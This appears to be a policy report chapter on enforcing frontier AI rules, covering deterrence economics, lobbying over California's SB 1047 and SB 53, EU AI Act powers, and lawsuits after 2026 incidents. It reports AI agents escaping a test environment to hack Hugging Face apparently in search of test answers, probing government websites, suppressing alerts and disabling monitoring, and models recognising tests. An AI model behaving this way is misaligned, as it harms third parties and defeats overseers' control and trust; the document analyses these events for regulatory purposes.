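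A company's choice is between obeying, cheating and leaving. Let V be what it earns by staying, over and above what it would earn by leaving, and let C be the cost of complying. An honest company still has a probability q of paying the fine F by mistake, so it stays if

V − C > qF.

It also has to prefer obeying to cheating, which requires (p − q)F > G, as before. Together the two conditions set a floor and a ceiling for the fine:

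G/(p − q) < F < (V − C)/q.

If p/q is at most 1 + G/(V − C), the floor is at or above the ceiling, so no fine will make the company both stay and obey.

Suppose a country's market would bring Halden $1.5 billion in profit over the life of its next model. If Halden left, it could skip the country's test, release the model early everywhere else, and earn an extra $1 billion. V is therefore only $500 million. Complying costs $100 million, and cheating while staying gains $1 billion. The table compares each choice with leaving.

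| Fine | p | q | Stay and obey | Stay and cheat | Halden's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 0.3 | 0.1 | +$100 million | +$500 million | cheat |
| $6 billion | 0.3 | 0.1 | −$200 million | −$400 million | leave |
| $3 billion | 0.6 | 0.1 | +$100 million | −$400 million | obey |
| $6 billion | 0.3 | 0.02 | +$280 million | −$400 million | obey |

Doubling the fine stops Halden from cheating, but it also makes staying too risky even if Halden is honest, so Halden leaves. Doubling the chance of catching a violation makes Halden obey without driving it out, provided the regulator does this with better evidence rather than by convicting more readily. Halden also stays and obeys if the regulator makes fewer mistakes, even with the larger fine.

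Rules in other countries matter as much. If every other country required the same test, Halden would gain nothing by leaving, and V would rise to $1.5 billion. Halden would then stay and obey under a $6 billion fine, even with the poorer detection and the higher rate of mistakes. Enforcement against competitors also raises V, because staying costs Halden less when rivals can't take advantage of its decision to stay.

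### What a regime can offer

A regulator can also raise V by offering a reward that a company loses if convicted, which makes staying more attractive and cheating more costly. In the first row of the table, where Halden cheats, a reward worth $2.5 billion would make obeying the best choice even if the fine and the inspectors stayed the same.

The most obvious reward for staying inside a regime is access to customers. A country with a large market can set demanding conditions for that access, but a small country has less to offer, so it has to keep compliance costs low and mistaken penalties rare.

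Access to advanced chips could be worth more, since a frontier developer can't train its next model without them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate enough chips for frontier training. He pointed out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But few governments have any control over the chip supply, so most can't offer this reward. Belfield conceded that the plan would be much less useful if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

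Government contracts are easier to offer. A ministry can require bidders to meet safety standards and exclude those that break them, but this has little effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers. It may also fail to influence an important supplier, because a government that runs its own services on a company's model will hesitate to ban that company.

Under mutual recognition, a safety assessment done in one country counts in others, so a company pays for it once and C falls. This is plausible because the rules are already similar. CSIS found that state and foreign frontier AI laws share four elements: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The danger is that companies will take their models to the most lenient regulator.

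Regulators in other industries also reward a good record with fewer inspections. This seems unwise for AI, because it would help a developer that waits to commit a single, very profitable violation.

### Do companies carry out threats to leave?

AI companies have often kept products out of the European Union, so it is the best available test of the threat to leave. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that, compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

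GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of them, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and the EU could not enforce them for another year. The data therefore show how companies respond to privacy regulators, but give little evidence of how they would respond to a safety regulator that could fine them.

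The difference between the EU and Britain fits the joining condition. Their data protection laws are similar, but GovAI suggests that the EU enforced its law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A company that can't tell what the law requires faces a higher q, and aggressive enforcement raises the cost of a mistake. Delays became rarer as regulators clarified the rules, but the companies also became more commercial over that time and had more to gain from selling everywhere. In the first five months of 2026, none of the companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

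Many of the absences were short or partial. OpenAI left the EU out when it extended Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to more countries in February 2025. Operator had reached the EU by 13 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant after privacy regulators objected to its training on Facebook and Instagram posts. It later launched the assistant in 41 European countries, but 9to5Mac reported that only text chat would be available at first.

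A dispute over Apple's Siri AI shows how hard it can be to tell a threat from a practical difficulty. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (June 2026) announced that the new assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to give rival assistants similar access to its devices. Apple had offered to launch Siri AI while phasing in a safer form of access over 18 months, and said the European Commission refused.

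The Commission's spokesman replied that the decision was Apple's alone and that the company had asked for an exemption (MacRumors, *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's*, 2026). Talks between Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner on 30 June ended with Siri AI still blocked (Stanciuc, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, 2026). In August the two sides were still giving conflicting accounts (Lefebvre, *Siri AI en Europe*, 2026). But Apple planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU, so it was withholding a feature from some devices while staying in the market.

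CEPA, a Washington think tank, described the same disagreement over earlier delays by Google, Apple and Meta. Many European policymakers thought the companies were trying to undermine the new rules, while the companies said they were being prudent. Both can be true, since a company unsure about the law has reason to wait and to complain publicly.

None of these companies left the EU altogether, so regulators should take a threat to withhold a product more seriously than a threat to abandon a large market. But withholding a model from Europeans doesn't stop the company from building it, and a dangerous model released elsewhere can still harm Europeans.

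### Changing the rule instead

Lobbying can cost far less than obeying or leaving. If a provision would cost Halden $1 billion, a campaign that raises the chance of its removal by ten percentage points is worth up to $100 million to the company. Competitors benefit too, so each company is tempted to let the others pay, but a small industry can share the cost through trade groups and political funds.

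California is the clearest example of enforcement provisions disappearing. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

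SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports. It has no shutdown requirement, no duty to withhold a dangerous model and no compulsory outside audit, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. An earlier draft required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. It's hard to say how much of the weakening was due to lobbying, because the bill's supporters also had to satisfy a governor who had already rejected a stricter bill.

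The smaller fines may matter less than the other losses. If a model's training compute cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones, far below the $1 billion Halden could gain. The duty to withhold a dangerous model would have mattered more, because a developer that withheld its model would have given up the gain from releasing early.

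The industry's political spending grew after the veto. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with commitments of more than $100 million, which is more than a hundred times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums paid for campaigns on AI policy in general, so they don't measure what companies would spend to defeat a particular penalty.

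The companies also argued that SB 1047 was badly designed. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic objected to the state enforcing detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew which practices worked. It preferred that companies write their own safety plans and answer for them if a catastrophe followed. The objection is serious because a vague standard raises q for honest developers, but legislators can meet it by defining the standard more precisely. After they amended the bill in August, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

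OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. But companies that moved would not have escaped the bill by doing so, because it also applied to developers elsewhere that did business in the state. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, objected that they couldn't control what others did with the copies. This is a real problem that better drafting would not remove. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, but SB 53 uses the same compute threshold.

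Companies sometimes also lobby for rules. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI and for placing outside evaluators at every frontier developer. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that these proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its competitors to do the testing it already does. In the terms used here, C would be low for Anthropic and high for everyone else. Karpf adds that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

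The model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests a less cynical explanation. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unable to bring that about by slowing down on its own. Support for testing doesn't show which explanation is right, because we would expect it under either one. Support for a power to halt the company's own next model would be better evidence of sincerity, because the company could lose its lead as a result.

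## What regulators could do in late 2026 and how the OpenAI incidents tested them

Of the laws that Western governments had written for frontier models by late 2026, only the EU's AI Act let a regulator call for a model's withdrawal, and that power was four months old. California and New York had settled for reports and modest fines. The first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.)

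### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Office should therefore know about a large model before its release, but the developer doesn't need the Office's approval to release it.

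The Commission's powers become more severe from Article 91 to Article 93. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must include its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and this can include access to the source code. The Office may do this if it can't tell from the documents whether the developer complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

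Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to start complying or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can instead offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. Before fining a developer, the Commission has to show it the preliminary findings, hear its reply and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The developer can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

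The same maximum fine applies whether a developer breaks one of the Act's duties, withholds documents, refuses access for a test or ignores a recall, so a developer that already expects the maximum risks little more by withholding documents. The recall power is similarly weak, because the Commission can only "request" a recall and fine a developer that refuses. Article 101 does not provide for a daily penalty that grows until the developer complies.

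These powers would still have helped in the nerve-agent case, since the AI Office could have examined Halden's model and then sought its recall. But it would probably have done so after the release in April, and EU procedures are slow. Under the Digital Markets Act, for example, the Commission opened cases against Apple and Meta in March 2024 and did not fine them until April 2025.

The AI Office first used the mildest of its powers, requesting information. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties. Some accounts give a later date, but Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers under the Act, so he is well placed to know. It is unclear how many developers received a request.

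Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected developers to have their documents ready, to have appointed an EU representative, and to have either signed the industry's code of practice or be meeting its standards another way. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about testing, incidents and security. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing. These steps let it learn more about developers, but it will need skilled staff to check what developers report.

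### What American regulators could do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers to set many of their own standards. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

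Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million, and no official can test a model or hold up its release. Each developer writes its own plan, so it can make the plan easier to follow by promising less. Publishing the plans is supposed to discourage this by letting customers and journalists compare companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not use it in 2026. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is still far too little to satisfy the deterrence condition for a company like Halden.

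The federal government took a different approach in September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets out four layers of checks, but it has no penalty and no enforcer. A signatory that ignores it risks harming its reputation and its relations with the White House, which may matter a good deal to a company that wants government contracts. The signatory may also face an indirect legal risk, because advertising a safety commitment and secretly breaking it may violate state laws against deceiving consumers.

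| Rule | In force | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can the enforcer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, but developers need no prior approval |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
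| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| White House Accord | Since September 2026 | Nobody | None | No |

### The OpenAI incidents

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on these models got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California alleges in its lawsuit that there were about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

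The attack did much less damage than it might have. Xinhua reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and that the company found no effect on its other customers' models, data or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier. It later found that the behaviour behind the attack had begun in its research environment more than two months before the break-in, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. OpenAI teams saw agents misbehaving in late May but raised no alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the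 attack, days after it happened. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a detailed technical report on 26 August.

In September, OpenAI disclosed more cases, in which its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents used the internet during training and testing (Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026)). DiMolfetta identified three of the targets as the Census Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education (*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026)). The research group Transluce found that the agents had tried and failed to reach data held by the Education Department's civil rights office, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *ИИ-агенты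 OpenAI пытались взломать сайты госведомств США* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report.

These incidents also happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). Altman admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing them.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there were. The California Attorney General's office says OpenAI told its investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 to the public. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) explain in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that these vary in severity and include attempts to get around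 guardrails or monitoring. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The larger count therefore seems to use a much broader definition, and is little help in judging whether OpenAI hid serious cases.

### Why California used an older law

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the Hugging Face attack became public, but state officials said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Apart from a few cases tied to catastrophic risk, losing control of a model is reportable under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

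SB 53 may still apply in other ways. It requires OpenAI to follow its published safety plan whether or not an incident is reportable, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. But he would have to show that those policies were part of the published plan. The law's ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risks and a developer's compliance with its plan, so a vague assurance about test security might fall outside it.

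Bonta had broader powers as attorney general. He announced a formal investigation in September, and on 30 September he subpoenaed OpenAI for information. On 16 November he sued the company and the foundation that controls it. The two laws on the complaint's title page, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, are much older than frontier AI.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under close monitoring, while knowing that the safeguards were inadequate. To win on this point, he has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not what a safe test environment looks like. But companies may respond by saying less about safety.

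In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing models endangers the whole community, like a factory that pollutes a river. If he wins, the court can order the company to remove the danger. American courts disagree about how broadly this doctrine applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. Since the agents did limited damage at Hugging Face, Bonta's case depends heavily on showing that further escapes are likely and could be much worse.

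He is asking for small fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would pay $400,000 together. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report all 80 and it had reported none, the maximum would have been $80 million. A court could also count violations by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement, and the total might then be very large. At $2,500 each, it would take 400,000 violations to match the $1 billion that Halden gained by skipping a test.

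Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations. But the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI wasn't selling, so it would be hard to calculate how much it profited from testing them carelessly. The most valuable remedy he could win is an order that changes how OpenAI tests its models.

He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that the company answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described some incidents in general terms. These are allegations, and OpenAI insists it has cooperated. If they are true, a company facing a fine of $2,500 per violation decided that it had more to lose by handing over documents than by withholding them.

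### Florida's request to stop development

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the Hugging Face attack, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and what the company said about its safety. The state filed in Highlands County, but OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported the move in July. A federal judge sent the case back because the claims rested on state consumer law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published on 10 September. The dispute over which court should hear the case took about two months and did not resolve any questions about ChatGPT's safety.

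On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). It would also bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. As evidence of danger, the motion cites the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, the incidents at US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal.

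This is the closest any of these cases comes to a power to block. A Florida judge can grant a temporary injunction if the state is likely to win, it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, no other remedy, such as damages, would be adequate, and the injunction would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is easy to argue if agents may attack a hospital or a power grid. The state may find it harder to connect the order to its original claims, because a company can mislead parents about a chatbot without being at fault in how it trains its next model. A county judge may also hesitate to control research in California.

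Uthmeier answered some of this in the motion by arguing that the industry had asked for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. An injunction would still serve a purpose, because OpenAI can end its pause whenever it likes and a court order would take that decision out of its hands.

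By early December, no ruling on Florida's request had been reported and California's case had barely begun, so neither state had forced OpenAI to change anything through the courts.

### The EU and the federal government

The Hugging Face attack happened weeks before the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first requests about five weeks after OpenAI announced the attack, but Mätzler links them to the end of the grace period and doesn't present them as a response to the attack. The questions on incidents and security for models with systemic risk would be a natural way for the AI Office to ask about the attack.

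The EU may not have authority over the incidents, though. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were running on experimental models. But under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's duty to manage systemic risk lasts for a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. It is unclear which reading a court would accept if OpenAI never sold the models. If the Article 2 exclusion applies, the EU's strongest powers don't cover the stage of development at which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

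Federal agencies were among the targets, but no federal law set safety rules for the models involved. Walker and Lotz described the federal government as declining to enact guardrails. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without permission. Prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended a break-in it learned about from the victim. They might argue that the company knew its agents were likely to escape, but recklessness about software is a weaker basis for a hacking charge than an order to hack.

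### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organizations. Pusateri responded similarly to Florida, saying OpenAI wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

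The complaint about being singled out has some merit. A court order would bind only OpenAI, so it could slow the company while competitors with similar problems carried on. But a prosecutor has to start with someone, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. If California wins, other laboratories would know that the same legal theory applies to any of them that oversold its safeguards.

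The steps that OpenAI lists are real improvements, but most came after the attack, and the company decides how far they go. Boone noted that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure hurts OpenAI's case in one sense, since the safeguards were still failing. But OpenAI published the finding voluntarily, and six weeks later it was evidence in a lawsuit. If companies are sued over what they voluntarily disclose, fewer will disclose such findings unless the law requires everyone to.

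### Which links of the chain held

The first failure was in detecting the problem. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, but its monitoring missed the attack in July, so the victim raised the alarm. Regulators relied on what Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers chose to reveal. California's investigators later obtained a count of incidents three times as high as the public one, but they say they still lack the details.

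The rule also failed, because the attack fell below SB 53's threshold and possibly outside the AI Act. Older laws partly filled the gap because they are broad enough to cover conduct that no legislator foresaw, but finding out whether they apply to a particular case takes a long trial.

Enforcement worked best at the stage of acting on the findings. California served its subpoena 71 days after OpenAI announced the attack and sued after 118 days, which is fast for a complex case against a large company. But frontier developers release several models a year, so OpenAI could have trained and released another before the state filed its complaint. By early December, the only halt to training was one OpenAI had imposed on itself.

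Changing the law may be the slowest step. California's legislature had to finish passing bills for 2026 by 31 August, and Pho reported on 9 September that the attack had not met SB 53's threshold. The next legislature convenes on 7 December. Any law it passes in 2027 will take effect on 1 January 2028, nearly a year and a half after the attack, unless two-thirds of legislators agree to treat the bill as urgent. SB 53 requires an annual review of some of its definitions, but that review concerns which models and developers the law covers, not the definition of an incident, which left out this attack.

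## Detecting violations inside AI companies

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. Most violations of AI rules have no victim who would notice them. If Halden skips a safety test and its model happens to behave well, nobody outside the company has a reason to complain. The regulator finds out only if someone inside the company reports the violation or gives the regulator access to check.

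Some duties are easy to check from outside. Anyone can read the safety framework that a developer publishes under California's SB 53, and the state's emergency office knows whether a developer has submitted a required summary. A regulator can also test a model once it is on sale. But the regulator can't see what a company is training, which tests it runs, or how its staff use a model before release, which is when OpenAI lost control of its agents.

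| Duty | What a regulator can see from outside | What only insiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether the company published one and what it promises | Whether staff follow it |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Whether a summary arrived | Which risks the company never assessed |
| Test a model before release | How the released model behaves | Which tests the company ran, skipped or repeated |
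| Report serious incidents | Which incidents the company reported | How many it had |

Punishment may therefore be almost certain for a missing document but very unlikely for a skipped test. A developer that weighs only penalties will file its paperwork on time and skimp on testing.

### Incident reports

Before a regulator receives an incident report, someone at the company has to notice that a model did something wrong, decide that the event meets the legal definition, and write it up. The company controls all three steps and can unintentionally fail at the first, as OpenAI did in July.

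In the EU, the definition itself is a weak point. Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. But legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and reused it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

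- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A model can do something alarming without causing any of the harms that companies must report under the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, applies the Act's definition to the attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack injured nobody, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

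The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters. The industry's code of practice has similar wording. Neither binds a court, and both leave other gaps. It is unclear whether a developer has to report a near miss, such as an escape that staff happen to stop in time, or a sharp rise in the risk that its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

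Models that a company uses only internally may fall outside the Act. LawAI thinks the EU had a stronger claim to a report on the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public during the incident. If all the agents had run on the internal model that did most of the damage, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting it.

OpenAI told the AI Office about that attack but did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of shared code, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty was partly to blame for the lack of a report. The AI Office could not tell from the report it received that another was missing.

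California's reports also contain very little. A developer has to give a "short and plain" description of the incident and say when it happened, why it is reportable and whether the model was in internal use. SB 53 doesn't let the emergency office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The summaries of internal risk are no more informative, because they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, and a developer that assesses less has less to report.

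California's governor has ordered officials to propose a better definition of an incident. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report certain observable events whether or not harm follows, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or someone gaining unauthorized access to its parameters. A company can tell whether such an event occurred, but has much more room to argue over whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", the test in the present law. LawAI would also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since otherwise their safest legal strategy would be to avoid looking for them.

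A wider definition would produce more reports, and a small office that received one for each of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in 2026 could easily miss the serious ones.

LawAI also suggests following aviation regulators in shielding companies from sanctions when they report themselves. This would help with accidents, which a company may otherwise hide for fear of a fine. The protection should not cover deliberate violations, because Halden could then skip a test, collect its $1 billion and avoid sanctions by reporting itself.

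### Audits and who chooses the auditor

An audit gives the regulator a second account of what happened, from someone outside the company. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from audits of polluting factories.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier industrial plants to hire auditors, who must measure the plants' pollution three times a year and send the results to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. But some plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them.

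Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. Half the plants, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
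- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

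Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread), mainly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Those plants faced the harshest penalties, which Gujarat's regulator reserved for readings far above the limit. Better information reduced pollution because the regulator was ready to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

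A developer that picks its own AI auditor is like a Gujarat plant under the old system. The EU's code of practice normally calls for independent evaluators, but the companies choose them. Some AI evaluators refuse payment from the companies they examine, which removes one reason to please them. But they still need those companies' permission to do further evaluations, and an organization whose work depends on access to frontier models has a lot to lose by offending the few companies that have them.

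Regulators could borrow most of the Gujarat system by accrediting auditors, assigning them to developers, paying them from a levy on developers, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. This would be harder to do well for AI. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. There are also few qualified auditors to assign, and companies legitimately worry about giving outsiders access to unreleased models. Repeat checks would work best on narrow factual claims, such as whether the company ran the tests it listed and whether its records match the results it published.

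Models that recognize when someone is testing them weaken the evidence that any test gives, whoever runs it.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who arrives shortly before a release sees the finished model but misses the months in which the company trained and used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development than the final tests. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on procedures that evaluators can examine only from inside the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

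In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

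METR had already been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, and that Anthropic did not pay for it. The team was small for a company of Anthropic's size, but it found something that outsiders could not have known.

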